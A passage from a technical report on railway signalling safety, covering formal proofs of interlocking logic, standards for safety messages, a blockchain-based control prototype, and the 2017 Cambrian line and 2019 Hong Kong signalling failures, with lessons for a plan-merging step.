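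An infeasible plan may be harmless. If the control centre had missed the overlap at X, the interlocking would have held one train at a signal for about two minutes, so in that case the repair prevents a delay. Two trains facing each other on a single track with nowhere to pass would block the line but not collide.

Conversely, a feasible plan may be dangerous. Suppose engineers have put a temporary weight limit on a bridge and nobody has entered it in the optimiser's model. A plan that sends a heavy freight train across the bridge may be free of overlaps and pass every check in the merge step. The interlocking would also grant the route if its rules contain no weight limit. More negotiation between the trains would not help, because they all use the same incomplete model.

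The terminology makes this distinction easy to miss. Oddi and colleagues say the merge guarantees both feasibility and compliance with safety constraints, but the conflicts they report are overlaps between trains. They also call the current plan a "fail-safe option" for each train. That plan is a useful fallback for the negotiation, but it is not a safe state in the sense of EN 50129, because it may itself send the freight train over the bridge.

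The experiments measured delay and the need for repairs. They did not estimate how often a merged plan would create a hazard. Trains in the simulation brake to keep their distance, so it could not have shown a collision caused by a bad plan.

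## Interlockings proved safe, central and distributed

A plan from the controller on the Italian line would reach the points and signals only through an interlocking, so the planner's safety depends on the interlocking being correct. An interlocking is deterministic and engineers can write down its rules, which makes mathematical proof possible. A proof covers every situation that the model of the system allows, including route requests no dispatcher would make, whereas tests cover only the situations a tester thought of.

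*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), a study of Belgian practice, notes that engineers prepare the data for each station by hand and make mistakes. A code review or a simulator easily reveals some of these, such as a missing condition for clearing a signal, but testing alone can miss others because nobody can test every possible scenario.

### From signalling principles to logic

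The Belgian railways use the Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s. It is also the most common computer-based interlocking on British main lines. Every SSI runs the same core software, and a separate file contains the rules for its station. Engineers call this file geographic data, although it resembles a program. The SSI runs the file in an endless loop, in which it reads the state of the track, points and signals, computes a response, and sends out commands.

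SafeCap, a tool that grew out of research at Newcastle University, checks the middle stage of that loop. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool works and what it found on real projects.

All signalling has to prevent collisions and derailments. The rule against collisions is easy to write in logic:

- for all trains *a* ≠ *b* and every track section *s*: not (authorised(*a*, *s*) and authorised(*b*, *s*))

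No two trains may have permission to be on the same track section at once. Computer scientists call this mutual exclusion, and *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi, 2024) describes an interlocking as a very elaborate protocol for it.

On a real railway, however, Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the absence of collisions in the strict sense. Drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal. Some normal movements also break the rule, as when two trains share a platform or couple together. SafeCap therefore checks signalling principles, the more detailed rules that experts have written into railway standards to keep the risk acceptable. One principle requires an overlap, a stretch of free track beyond a red signal where a train that overruns can stop safely.

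In 2022 SafeCap checked 55 of these properties. Two of them look like this in plain logic, where → means "implies":

- for every set of points *p*: commanded_to_move(*p*) → every track section over *p* is clear
- for every route *r*: newly_set(*r*) → every sub route of *r* is locked

A sub route is a part of a route that the interlocking can lock and free separately. Neither property mentions a particular station. *Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on explaining failed verifications, also separates general conditions from the details of a station. A general condition refers to relations such as "these two track units are adjacent", a description of the layout supplies the facts, and a model of the actual interlocking completes the problem. Cimatti and colleagues want to go further for the Italian network and prove the general logic itself, because earlier results applied to only one station.

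### Checking a program one update at a time

SafeCap proves properties by induction, because an SSI program has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potential states, too many to examine individually. It checks that each property holds when the system starts, and that every possible update of the program preserves it. If both are true, the property holds for as long as the system runs, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order.

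In an invented example of the check, the required property is that sub route U stays locked from the moment route R is set until the train has passed. One update in the program sets R and locks U in the same step, which preserves the property. Another frees U whenever the track section under it is clear. SafeCap looks for a state in which the property holds before this second update and fails after it. It finds one in which R is set, the train has not arrived yet, and the section is clear. The program would then release the track in front of the train, so the engineer has to add a condition that the train has already passed.

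Each pair of a property and an update gives one small conjecture of this kind, so the number of conjectures is the number of updates multiplied by the 55 properties. The table shows three projects that Iliasov and colleagues had recently completed.

| Interlocking | Routes | Sets of points | Possible updates | Conjectures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 11,078 | 609,000 | 37 seconds |
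| Y | 64 | 29 | 4,462 | 245,000 | 3 seconds |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 112,560 | 6.2 million | 265 seconds |

Z has about a third more routes than X but ten times as many updates. According to Iliasov and colleagues, the difficulty depends mostly on how deeply the program nests its subroutines, and much less on station size. Because a check takes minutes, engineers can repeat it after every change to the program.

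Induction can report false violations, because it also considers states that satisfy the property but never occur in practice. SSI programs often contain shortcuts from when processing power was scarce. For example, several sub routes may lock a group of points that always move together. The program may test only whether the last of these sub routes is free, since a train frees them in order. Without that fact, SafeCap would consider a state in which the last sub route is free and an earlier one is still locked, and would report a violation. The remedy is to state the order as a separate property and prove that too.

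SafeCap still left fewer than one in 10,000 true conjectures unproved. At that rate, there could be up to about 600 false alarms for Z. These take up engineers' time but do not hide errors, because SafeCap reports every conjecture it cannot prove.

### What SafeCap found

Over two years, the team checked 26 British interlockings from several suppliers. Six were trials on data with known errors, some of them planted deliberately. SafeCap consistently found these errors in minutes, where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks. The other 20 were live projects, on which the industry had begun to require automated verification. The findings fell into four groups:

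- errors that engineers had to correct
- vulnerabilities, where another property currently makes the violation impossible, but a change to seemingly unrelated data could make it possible
- intentional violations, such as a siding where trains may shunt back and forth without the signaller
- false alarms.

Iliasov and colleagues do not say how many were in each group, so it is unclear how many serious errors the usual checks would have missed. The vulnerabilities may be the most useful result, because a reviewer who reads only the changed lines is unlikely to notice them.

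The proofs are automatic, but a signalling engineer still has to classify each finding, and a specialist in formal methods sometimes has to adjust the properties or the way the tool searches for proofs. An engineer who mistook an error for an intentional violation would leave it in the program.

### How the proof enters a safety case

In 2022 SafeCap had only an advisory role. Manual checks and tests continued, so they could still catch an error that the tool missed. The team wanted to let suppliers replace some of that work with SafeCap, and had started a safety case for this under the European common safety method. They planned to extend the safety case in stages, from advisory use to replacing either manual checking or testing, and then to replacing both.

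The safety case treats the SafeCap tool and the properties separately. For the tool, the team keeps a hazard log and assesses each risk. The main hazards are that SafeCap misinterprets the program or fails to report a violation, either of which could leave a serious error undetected.

The team relies on codes of practice for the properties. The signalling principles come from standards based on expert review, risk assessment and two centuries of railway operation, so the team only has to show that each formula matches a clause in a standard. When one principle depends on others, the team uses a diagram to break the argument into smaller goals.

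The proof is valid only under certain application conditions. Installers must place trackside equipment as the plans show and wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the data. Points that move together on the plan must also move together on the ground. If they don't, the shortcut described above would be unsafe even though SafeCap had proved the program correct.

### Trains that reserve their own track

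A central interlocking can be too expensive for a quiet local line. The Berlin company INSY therefore designed RELIS 2000, in which computers on trains and beside the track share the work and communicate through mobile phone networks. *Formal Development and Verification of a Distributed Railway Control System* (Haxthausen and Peleska, 2000) generalised the design and proved its main control algorithm safe.

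Each set of points, and each boundary between two track sections, has a switch box. The box records how its points are set, which train has locked them, which directions of travel each adjoining section allows, and which train has reserved each section that leads to the box. There are no signals. A train's computer may let it enter the next section only under three conditions:

1. The section allows the train's direction of travel.
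2. The next switch box has set its points for the train and locked them.
3. The train holds a reservation for the section at every switch box to which the section leads.

Suppose a train is about to pass box 1 and enter a two-way section that ends at box 2. Its computer sends a request to both boxes. If neither has a reservation for another train, both record one for this train, and box 1 also sets and locks its points. The boxes send back their updated records, and the train's computer checks the three conditions. If any of them fails, the train must stop before the section. Once the last wagon has passed box 1, that box deletes its lock and its reservations for the train. The train remains protected because another train would need a reservation at both boxes, and box 2 still holds the first train's reservation.

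The proof uses two definitions of safety. No two trains may occupy the same section, and no train may run off the end of the network or across points that are not set for it. Haxthausen and Peleska then define a stricter condition, called *consistent*, which also covers reservations, locks and directions. They prove three things:

- Every consistent state is safe.
- Every permitted event leads from one consistent state to another. For a train *t* that moves in state σ, this means: consistent(σ) and can_move(σ, *t*) → consistent(move(σ, *t*)).
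- If two events are permitted at the same time, neither one invalidates the permission for the other.

The last requirement matters especially when control is distributed. Without it, two trains might both find the same section free and both enter it.

Haxthausen and Peleska built the proof through five increasingly detailed specifications and checked each step with software. The proof holds for any number of trains and any size of network, but only if the network is simple enough that every section has one clear direction towards each of two end stations. Haxthausen and Peleska say that large high-speed networks need other methods.

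The proof also assumes that the train and the switch boxes have matching records whenever a train's computer makes a decision. A protocol of requests and replies is meant to ensure this, but Haxthausen and Peleska do not prove that it works when messages are late or lost. The model also leaves out time, so a separate function has to calculate when a train must brake. If that function is not dependable enough, the railway also needs overlaps and protection from trains on adjoining tracks. Some hazards cannot be described without time. German rules, for example, treat a level crossing as unsafe if the lights have been red for too long, because drivers may start to ignore them.

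The algorithm does not specify which train goes first on a single-track line, because any order is safe under the three conditions. A planner, even a learned one, could therefore choose the order without affecting the proof, much as a shield lets a learned system choose among safe actions.

### Proving each node separately

In *Safety Interlocking as a Distributed Mutual Exclusion Problem*, Fantechi and Haxthausen apply two-phase commit, a method from databases, to interlocking. In one version, every set of points and every track section on a route has its own computer, or node, and the nodes form a chain. A train's request goes to the first node. Each node that is ready passes the request on, and the last one sends back an OK. As the OK travels back along the chain, each node commits to the train. The train gets the route only when the OK reaches the first node. If any node is not ready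 or receives no answer in time, all the nodes cancel.

The property to prove is that the first node commits only if every node on the route is ready. A model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, can prove this directly for short chains, but with around ten nodes it already takes too long. Fantechi and Haxthausen therefore divide the proof into three statements:

- A node commits only when it is ready and, unless it is the last, has received an OK from the next node.
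- A node sends an OK to the previous node only when it is ready.
- The network never delivers an OK that the next node did not send.

If the first node has received an OK, the second must have sent it after the third had sent one, and so on to the end of the route. Fantechi and Haxthausen proved the first two statements for each type of node with a model checker, and the proofs hold for a chain of any length. The third statement is an assumption about network security. If a message is lost, the train does not get its route and has to try again, but a forged OK could give it a route that is not clear.

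The method does not guarantee that a train will ever get its route. Two trains could keep blocking each other's requests, and Fantechi and Haxthausen leave that problem to later work.

Fantechi, Haxthausen and Nielsen (2017) verified similar designs in *Model Checking Geographically Distributed Interlocking Systems Using UMC*, checking several protocols and using the models to compare alternatives. Fantechi and Haxthausen also describe a patent in which trains negotiate a route with each other and then reserve it, but the patent gives no details of the protocol. They report that railways still prefer central interlockings in practice.

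### Seven ways a message can go wrong

EN 50159 is the European standard for sending safety messages over networks not designed for safety. A new edition is due to replace the 2010 edition. The final vote on it ended in May 2026, and iTeh's standards catalogue lists 9 July 2026 as the publication date.

The standard treats the network as untrusted, so the equipment at each end has to detect errors. It distinguishes seven types of error, which CENELEC defines in the January 2025 draft. The examples in the table are invented and assume that trains receive permissions by radio.

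| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A message disappears | A cancellation never reaches the train |
| Delay | A message arrives later than intended | A permission arrives after it has expired |
| Repetition | The same message arrives more than once | Yesterday's permission arrives again today |
| Wrong order | Messages arrive in a different sequence | A cancellation arrives before the permission it should cancel |
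| Corruption | The data in a message change | A permission for section 12 becomes one for section 13 |
| Insertion | An extra message enters the stream | A train receives a permission meant for another |
| Masquerade | Someone makes an inserted message look authentic | An attacker sends a false permission |

Sequence numbers reveal missing, repeated or out-of-order messages, and time stamps reveal delayed ones. Names for the sender and receiver help detect inserted messages. A safety code, which the sender computes from the message, reveals corruption. An attacker could compute an ordinary safety code too, so protection against masquerade requires a cryptographic code with a secret key.

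The standard divides networks into three categories. In category 1, the number of participants is fixed and the risk of unauthorised access is negligible. Categories 2 and 3 are open networks, and in category 3 the risk of unauthorised access is high enough to require cybersecurity measures under other standards. A system like RELIS 2000, which uses public mobile networks, would probably belong in category 3.

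These defences can establish that a message is recent, complete and from the right sender, but not that its content is correct, so a train could send a dangerous plan in a message that passes every check.

### Railway control on a blockchain

*Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (Kuperberg, 2021) describes a prototype that combined interlocking and traffic management on ordinary cloud computers. A team at DB Systel, Deutsche Bahn's IT subsidiary, built it mainly for branch lines with outdated equipment. The prototype used a blockchain, a shared record that many organisations each hold a copy of and add to by an agreed voting rule. A program called a smart contract contains the safety rules. When a train requests a route, several nodes run this program on their own copies of the record, and the request succeeds only if enough of them approve.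 The railway regulator could have a veto over changes to the program.

Kuperberg explains why agreements between pairs of trains would not be enough. Suppose trains X, Y and Z are on a single-track line with a passing loop. While X and Y are negotiating for X to enter the loop's empty lower track, Y and Z agree that Z will take the same track. If X and Y then conclude their agreement without considering Z, X will head for a track that Z is about to occupy. The overlap between trains A and D on the Italian line had a similar cause, but the merge step detected it. In the prototype, the nodes put all requests into one sequence and check each against the state of the whole network.

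The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. *n* trains form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 2,415 for the 70 trains that Kuperberg assumes for a busy regional network. A single shared record avoids these separate negotiations. Kuperberg estimates that a major freight corridor with 600 trains would need about 630 new entries per second on average, while other researchers had reached 20,000 per second with similar software. But an average does not guarantee that any particular answer arrives in time, and Kuperberg says that peaks and worst-case delays need further study.

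Kuperberg considers SILs useful for software as "do your best" guidelines, but he says they guarantee nothing about the outcome and that railways need an additional approach designed for software. To illustrate, he uses the strictest rate in the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, to calculate that a system with 100 functions at SIL 4 would run for more than 1,142 years before its first systematic software error. At the other end of the band, the figure would be about 114 years. Kuperberg is right that a SIL does not guarantee how often software will fail, but his example assumes that it does by applying the rate to software errors, whereas EN 50129 quantifies only random failures.

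The prototype was still far from certification. In February 2021, the team was seeking funding for the next stage and expected the approval process to need a seven-figure budget.

### Why agreement does not make a decision correct

A consensus protocol ensures that nodes record the same decision. If the nodes all run the same program on the same data, they will also make the same mistakes, like the three identical computers in a two-out-of-three interlocking. If a faulty sensor reports an occupied section as clear, every node will accept the report, and the blockchain will protect the false entry against tampering.

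Agreement does protect against conflicting decisions. Suppose a cable fault splits the network in two, and each half gives a different train permission to enter the same single-track line. Kuperberg shows how a voting rule prevents this. If there are *a* voting nodes and every decision needs *m* approvals, the condition is

2*m* > *a*.

In a five-node network where approval requires three votes, for example, only one side can have enough votes if the network splits. The other side can't approve anything until the connection returns.

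This rule is not sufficient if nodes can be dishonest, or faulty in a way that makes them give different answers to different partners. Two groups of three out of five nodes may have only one node in common, and a dishonest node could approve both decisions. In general, two groups of *m* nodes share at least 2*m* − *a*. If up to *F* nodes may be dishonest, at least one of the shared nodes must be honest, so 2*m* − *a* > *F*. The system should also keep working if the *F* dishonest nodes refuse to vote, which requires *m* ≤ *a* − *F*. Both conditions can hold only if

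*a* > 3*F*.

It therefore takes at least four nodes, with three approvals for each decision, to tolerate one dishonest node. Kuperberg points out that adding nodes without raising the number of approvals can make the system less safe. With six nodes and a threshold of three, a divided network could make two conflicting decisions even if every node were honest.

The formula assumes that only a few nodes fail at once. If all of them run the same flawed program, then *F* = *a* and no voting rule helps. Learned agents trained in the same simulator could likewise share a blind spot. In the negotiation on the Italian line, the trains could also reach full consensus even if one were dishonest, because a train that always refused to change its plan might force its neighbours to adapt.

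This kind of voting, like voting between the computers of an interlocking, works less well if the program is non-deterministic. Kuperberg notes that smart contracts do not have to be fully deterministic.

### Wrong properties, wrong data and unproved hardware

A proof covers only the properties someone has written down. The SafeCap team kept adding properties, so an interlocking that passed an early set of checks might violate a property added later. Researchers disagree about how to find a complete list. Haxthausen and Peleska start from general rules against collisions and derailments, and argue that completeness is almost impossible to check if engineers write only detailed rules for a particular design. Iliasov and colleagues start from detailed rules because they think the general ones cannot be proved for a real railway.

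Haxthausen and Peleska define safety clearly by leaving braking, excessive speed and complex networks out of their model. SafeCap handles real main-line stations, but its list of properties depends on the long experience behind the signalling standards. A merge step has no such history, so engineers would have to work from general hazards and accept simplifications like those in Haxthausen and Peleska's model.

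An interlocking with a correct safety proof can also be unsafe if its data are wrong, and data errors have caused dangerous signalling failures in service. Most British station plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files, so someone has to help turn them into a mathematical model. SafeCap can detect a conflict between the plan and the program, but not a mistake that appears in both. In a distributed interlocking, every node needs correct information about its neighbours, and Fantechi and Haxthausen expect that ensuring this will become the main effort in certification. They also warn that a train with an outdated map would be dangerous. Siemens Mobility automates part of the data validation with a model-checking tool developed by Peleska et al. (2021).

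A proof about a program does not cover the equipment that runs it. SafeCap leaves the SSI hardware, core software and trackside wiring to other safety cases. The blockchain prototype would depend on much more unproved software, including the Java runtime and many outside libraries, which Kuperberg says would take disproportionate effort to inspect by hand. Even a fully proved program would clear a signal into an occupied section if a failed input circuit reported the section as unoccupied, so the hardware must still meet its own THR.

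## Two failures of railway signalling software, in Wales and Hong Kong

The signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales and the new system for Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line contained no learned components. The European standards applied to both, and each project had an independent safety assessor. In October 2017, four trains in Wales ran without speed limits meant to protect people at level crossings. In March 2019, two trains collided during a test in Hong Kong. Both events happened after a computer restarted or handed over to another, which left the new state incomplete.

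### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces lineside signals with radio messages. The radio block centre, the trackside computer that issues movement authorities, also sends each train its highest permitted speed, which appears on a screen in the cab.

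In 2017 the Cambrian Coast line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all at level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train. No trackside signs marked them. The sequence of events comes from *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. Such conflicts made the radio block centre restart, which happened 10 to 12 times a year. After the restart, the radio block centre no longer had any of the seven restrictions in its memory, but the signallers' screen showed them all in place, so the signallers let trains run again at about 23:19.

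The next morning, three trains passed over the line without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train ran at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. No accident followed. Several more restarts failed to restore the restrictions. Normal service resumed at 15:50, after staff had re-entered every restriction by hand and a test train had confirmed them.

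### One program behind both the data and the check

Signallers entered temporary speed restrictions at the terminal of a separate system called GEST. Its server sent them to the radio block centre and reported to the terminal which ones the centre held. A restart erased the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, though not the track layout or permanent speed limits, so GEST had to send the restrictions again each time.

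Three threads, or parts of a program that run side by side, did this work on the server. One exchanged messages with the terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the "Operation thread", passed data between the other two and compared the restrictions in the radio block centre with those the signallers had entered.

By the restart on 19 October, the Operation thread had almost certainly stopped. The other two threads kept running, so the alarms that monitored their links every half second stayed silent. No alarm monitored the Operation thread. The radio block centre received no restrictions and operated as if there were none. The terminal received updates only when something changed, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, each with a green flag. It also activated the button that signallers use to release trains.

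RAIB could not be certain why the thread stopped, because staff deleted the database and overwrote logs while restoring the service. A corrupted database entry is the most likely cause. GEST stored each restriction in two formats, one based on kilometres and the other on distance from a track beacon, and gave both the same identity. In laboratory tests, the thread stopped if the identities did not match when a server reloaded its data. An "unknown exception" message then appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

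The signallers did have one possible clue. After a normal restart, the flags disappeared and came back one by one as the restrictions loaded, but this time they would all have come back at once. The signallers had no duty to watch the flags return and no training that would have explained the difference.

### A SIL 2 system and a human check

The European specifications required the trackside equipment to meet a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour and SIL 4, with no exemption for temporary speed restrictions. GEST had only SIL 2. To compensate, its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), required a signaller to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list after every restart, before releasing any trains.

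This check could work only if the screen's information about what the radio block centre held came from a source independent of the upload. But the Operation thread handled both the upload and the display. When it stopped, the restrictions disappeared, but the screen showed them as in place.

Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified the separate data paths needed for this independence. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the software requirements for programmers in Spain, using system requirements translated from French. The software requirements omitted one system requirement, that the radio block centre's reports update the display permanently. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably did not know that separate data paths were necessary.

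The hazard analysis covered the incorrect display of restrictions and led to a safety requirement that the displayed data always match the data from the radio block centre. However, the test assigned to that requirement did not establish whether the data would still match after a software failure. Ansaldo also could not produce a theoretical analysis of a stopped thread.

### What the assessor in Wales had examined

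Much of the safety argument for GEST came from another project, a version Ansaldo was developing for the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. In its safety report for Wales, Ansaldo argued that the French version met SIL 2 and that the Welsh changes preserved this. It did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

Engineers later changed the French system so that temporary restrictions survived a restart, because maintenance staff entered the restrictions in France and the signallers had no GEST terminal on which to check them. The change also happened to remove the weakness that later appeared in Wales. Ansaldo could have made the same change to the Cambrian system, but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers checked their screen.

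The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a finding in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because SNCF had not required one. It supplied SNCF's review of a document about the entire French system. The review raised five issues relevant to GEST, all of which the French project had closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its finding, although the French system was not yet in service and could still change.

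The assessor could have asked for more evidence or left the finding open. Either would have made the gap more visible to the panel that approved the system at Network Rail, the infrastructure owner. RAIB thinks a rigorous safety case for GEST would probably have exposed the flaw. But neither the assessor nor Network Rail's review groups had a remit to critically assess GEST's detailed requirements. Another body assessed the project against European interoperability rules, which did not cover GEST. Network Rail countersigned the safety report, although it probably lacked the experience to review the requirements in enough detail.

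RAIB made five recommendations:

1. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its own role when it buys safety-critical software.
2. Hitachi should review its safety processes, including how it identifies missing separate data paths and protects software against corrupted data.
3. Network Rail should improve how it collects and shares lessons from software failures.
4. Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff on the Cambrian lines save failure data before restoring service.
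5. Hitachi should provide a technical solution, at SIL 4, that ensures the restrictions are correct after a restart.

In the meantime, staff followed every automatic restart with a manual one and checked the upload on a data logger connected to the system's internal data lines. This gave them a source of information other than the GEST screen. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, tracked the recommendations in letters to RAIB. The second recommendation was complete by December 2020, according to ORR's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020). Stewart (2024), writing for the regulator under the same title, reported the third and fifth as "Closed" only in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

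### A collision during a test in Hong Kong

In 2015, MTR Corporation, Hong Kong's metro operator, ordered new signalling for seven lines from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. Tests on the Tsuen Wan Line began in late 2016 and ran at night, when no passengers were travelling. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong, gives the government's account of what went wrong in its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

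Each zone of the line had three computers. The primary computer controlled the trains, and a "hot standby" with the same data could replace it at any moment. If both failed, a third computer, the "warm standby", would take over, but it received only part of the data. The supplier's existing systems had no warm standby, but MTR had asked for one to meet its strict availability targets.

If faulty data made the first two computers fail, a complete copy of their data could make the third fail in the same way. The active computer therefore left six kinds of data, including the data on conflict zones, out of the updates it sent the third computer every 100 milliseconds. A conflict zone is an area, such as a crossover where trains change tracks, that the computer must prevent two trains from entering at once.

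The third computer had to rebuild the missing data when it took control. For each conflict zone, it had to combine current information from trackside and signalling equipment, such as how many trains were using the zone, with fixed information from its own database, such as the zone's identity. A programming error prevented the subroutine that did this from running, so the third computer had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station.

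On 18 March 2019, MTR used 34 trains to practise for a rush-hour failure of both the primary computer and the hot standby. The third computer took control of the line between Central and Sham Shui Po. At 2:44 am, a train entering Central at 19 km/h hit another leaving over the crossover at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop button, but it could not stop in time. The collision damaged three cars of one train and derailed part of the other. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

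### Why tests and reviews missed the error

A software change in July 2017 introduced the error. The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive, such as route requests and the limits of movement authorities, but omitted conflict zones. Testers and reviewers who worked from these documents had no reason to check whether the computer rebuilt the conflict zones correctly.

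The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover the third computer either. Neither the factory tests nor the tests on the line included a full simulation of conflicting routes after the first two computers had failed, although the equipment to run one was available. When investigators later ran the same software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, the simulated trains collided in the same way.

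Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert at Imperial College London who advised EMSD, pointed out that simulations depend on the situations their designers imagine. EMSD argued that the contractor should have gone beyond the software documents because a non-standard computer required a full risk assessment and as much simulation as possible.

The independent safety assessor, Arthur D. Little, had warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in safety assurance could lead to an unsafe event. In February and March 2019 it said it was not convinced that the system fully complied with international standards. It also thought the probability of an unsafe event was unacceptably high, because many potential safety problems had emerged in the core software after its certification.

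MTR postponed the opening of the new system by six months but continued the drills. The assessor was responsible for establishing that the system was safe before it carried passengers, but not for establishing whether it was ready for tests with trains. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, found such poor communication on the project that staff had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills.

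Better use of the assessor's warnings might not have prevented the collision. The warnings concerned the development process as a whole, and Smith noted that nobody had clearly told MTR to stop testing. Extra checks of the software, mostly complete by 1 March, had failed to reveal the error. The contractor had missed the February date for an independent software audit. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, but its consultant was doubtful.

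MTR's investigation panel identified three mistakes by the contractor, according to a blog summary by Tang (2019). The contractor did not clearly document that the third computer would receive no conflict zone data, and its software failed to rebuild the data and let that computer take control without it. EMSD's findings did not conflict with the panel's, but EMSD criticised the panel's report for leaving out how MTR's project team had supervised the work. When it announced the results, EMSD said MTR should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor.

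### What changed before the new system opened

The contractor replaced its software team and introduced a stricter development process. In the Legislative Council's *Progress Update on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2021), MTR compared the work's complexity to that of creating new software. MTR also promised to extend the assessor's remit to tests with trains, simulate more scenarios, and set up a joint safety committee with the contractor to manage testing. Tests on the line would resume with a single train, and only after EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe.

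The government planned to open the line with only the primary computer and the hot standby, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). Trains could then use the new signalling sooner, and MTR would consider adding the third computer later.

The new system entered service on 15 March 2026, almost eight years after the original target of May 2018. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026) reported that each train had completed at least 200 km of test runs over 18 months. MTR kept the old signalling available as a backup, according to The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected*.

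### Where the faults lay

| Stage | Cambrian line | Tsuen Wan Line |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | No requirement for separate upload and display paths | Conflict zones missing from the list of data not copied to the third computer |
| Design | Restrictions in memory that a restart erased, and one unmonitored thread for both upload and display | No check for conflict zones before the third computer took control |
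| Programming | No effective protection against corrupted data | Subroutine for rebuilding conflict zones did not run |
| Data | Probably a corrupted database entry | No known error in the stored data |
| Integration | Evidence from an unfinished French system | A third computer in a product that normally had two |
| Assessment | Serious finding closed on weak evidence | Remit did not cover tests with trains |

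The main fault on the Cambrian line was in the specification. Corrupted data probably triggered the failure, but a requirement for separate paths would have let the signallers see that the restrictions were missing. In Hong Kong, the immediate cause was a programming error, and the gap in the specification allowed it to go undetected through more than a year and a half of testing.

The weakness in both cases was in enforcement, and neither proves that the standards lacked a necessary rule. EN 50129 already required designers to look for single points of failure, and EN 50128 required them to document software functions well enough to test them. TPD System Asia concluded that the Hong Kong project had not complied with either standard. Both projects produced safety cases, and both were running trains before anyone discovered that an important part of the argument was missing.

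### What two cases can say about frequency

The two systems were chosen for study because they failed, so they cannot show how often certified signalling fails dangerously. The Cambrian system had run for about 6.6 years, or 58,000 hours, when it lost the restrictions. One dangerous failure in that time is a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. If 99 similar systems had each run for as long without such a failure, the rate across all 100 would be a hundred times lower.

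The Cambrian case shows that a run of successes can prove little. At 10 restarts a year, the system would have restarted about 65 times before the incident, and RAIB notes that restarts had been more frequent in the early years. A tester who restarted it 65 times might therefore have found nothing wrong. The flaw appeared only after a database entry became corrupted, the standby GEST server took over and read it, and the radio block centre then restarted.

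A reliable failure rate would require records of dangerous failures and operating hours from many installations. Britain had no good system for collecting them. The rail industry introduced a standard form for signalling failures in 2008, but left the failure categories for this type of signalling blank, both in that version and in the one that replaced it in 2016. Network Rail recorded defects on the Cambrian lines locally, but RAIB found no formal process for learning from such data.

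Simon French, then RAIB's chief inspector, said in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019) that much of the experience with the pilot system had been positive, but that some incidents had been potentially dangerous. He gave no figures. The Hong Kong collision provides even less evidence about signalling in service, because the new system had not yet carried passengers. The old system was not involved and kept running until 2026.

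### Incomplete state in a merge step

In both cases, missing data had the same effect as permission. The radio block centre in Wales had no restrictions in its memory, so it sent none. The third computer in Hong Kong had no data on the conflict zone at Central, so it let both trains enter.

A check for overlapping paths has the same weakness. Suppose the control centre on the Italian line fails, and a standby takes over with the paths of only 39 of the 40 trains. The merge step would find no overlap with the fortieth train because it would have no path for that train to compare, and the merged plan would appear feasible. The interlocking would still keep the trains apart, but it could not enforce a restriction missing from both the standby and the interlocking, such as the temporary weight limit on the bridge.

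A merge step therefore needs to distinguish "no restriction" from "no data". It could compare its data with a separate list of all the trains and restrictions it should have, and issue no plan until every item is present. The Hong Kong software had no such condition for taking control. The list must also reach the merge step by a separate path, because if one faulty program supplies both the data and the list, they may agree and both be wrong, like the green flags in Wales.

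Formal proof can cover a handover between computers if engineers treat the handover as a new start. A proof by induction like SafeCap's would then have to begin from every state in which the standby computer could take control, including states with trains already moving. In Hong Kong, the crossover was unprotected from the moment the third computer took over, so correct updates after that would not have been enough.

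Recovery is harder when the merge step is non-deterministic. A standby can rebuild the number of trains in a conflict zone from trackside equipment, because there is only one correct answer. It cannot reliably rebuild a merged plan by having the agents negotiate again, since they may produce a different plan while some trains are still following the old one. The standby needs a stored copy of the plan, which carries the risk of copying faulty data that MTR's contractor was trying to avoid. Without a copy, the railway must hold the trains until all of them have the new plan. If learned agents carry information from one round of negotiation to the next, the standby needs to recover that too.

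## The European software standard's advice against machine learning

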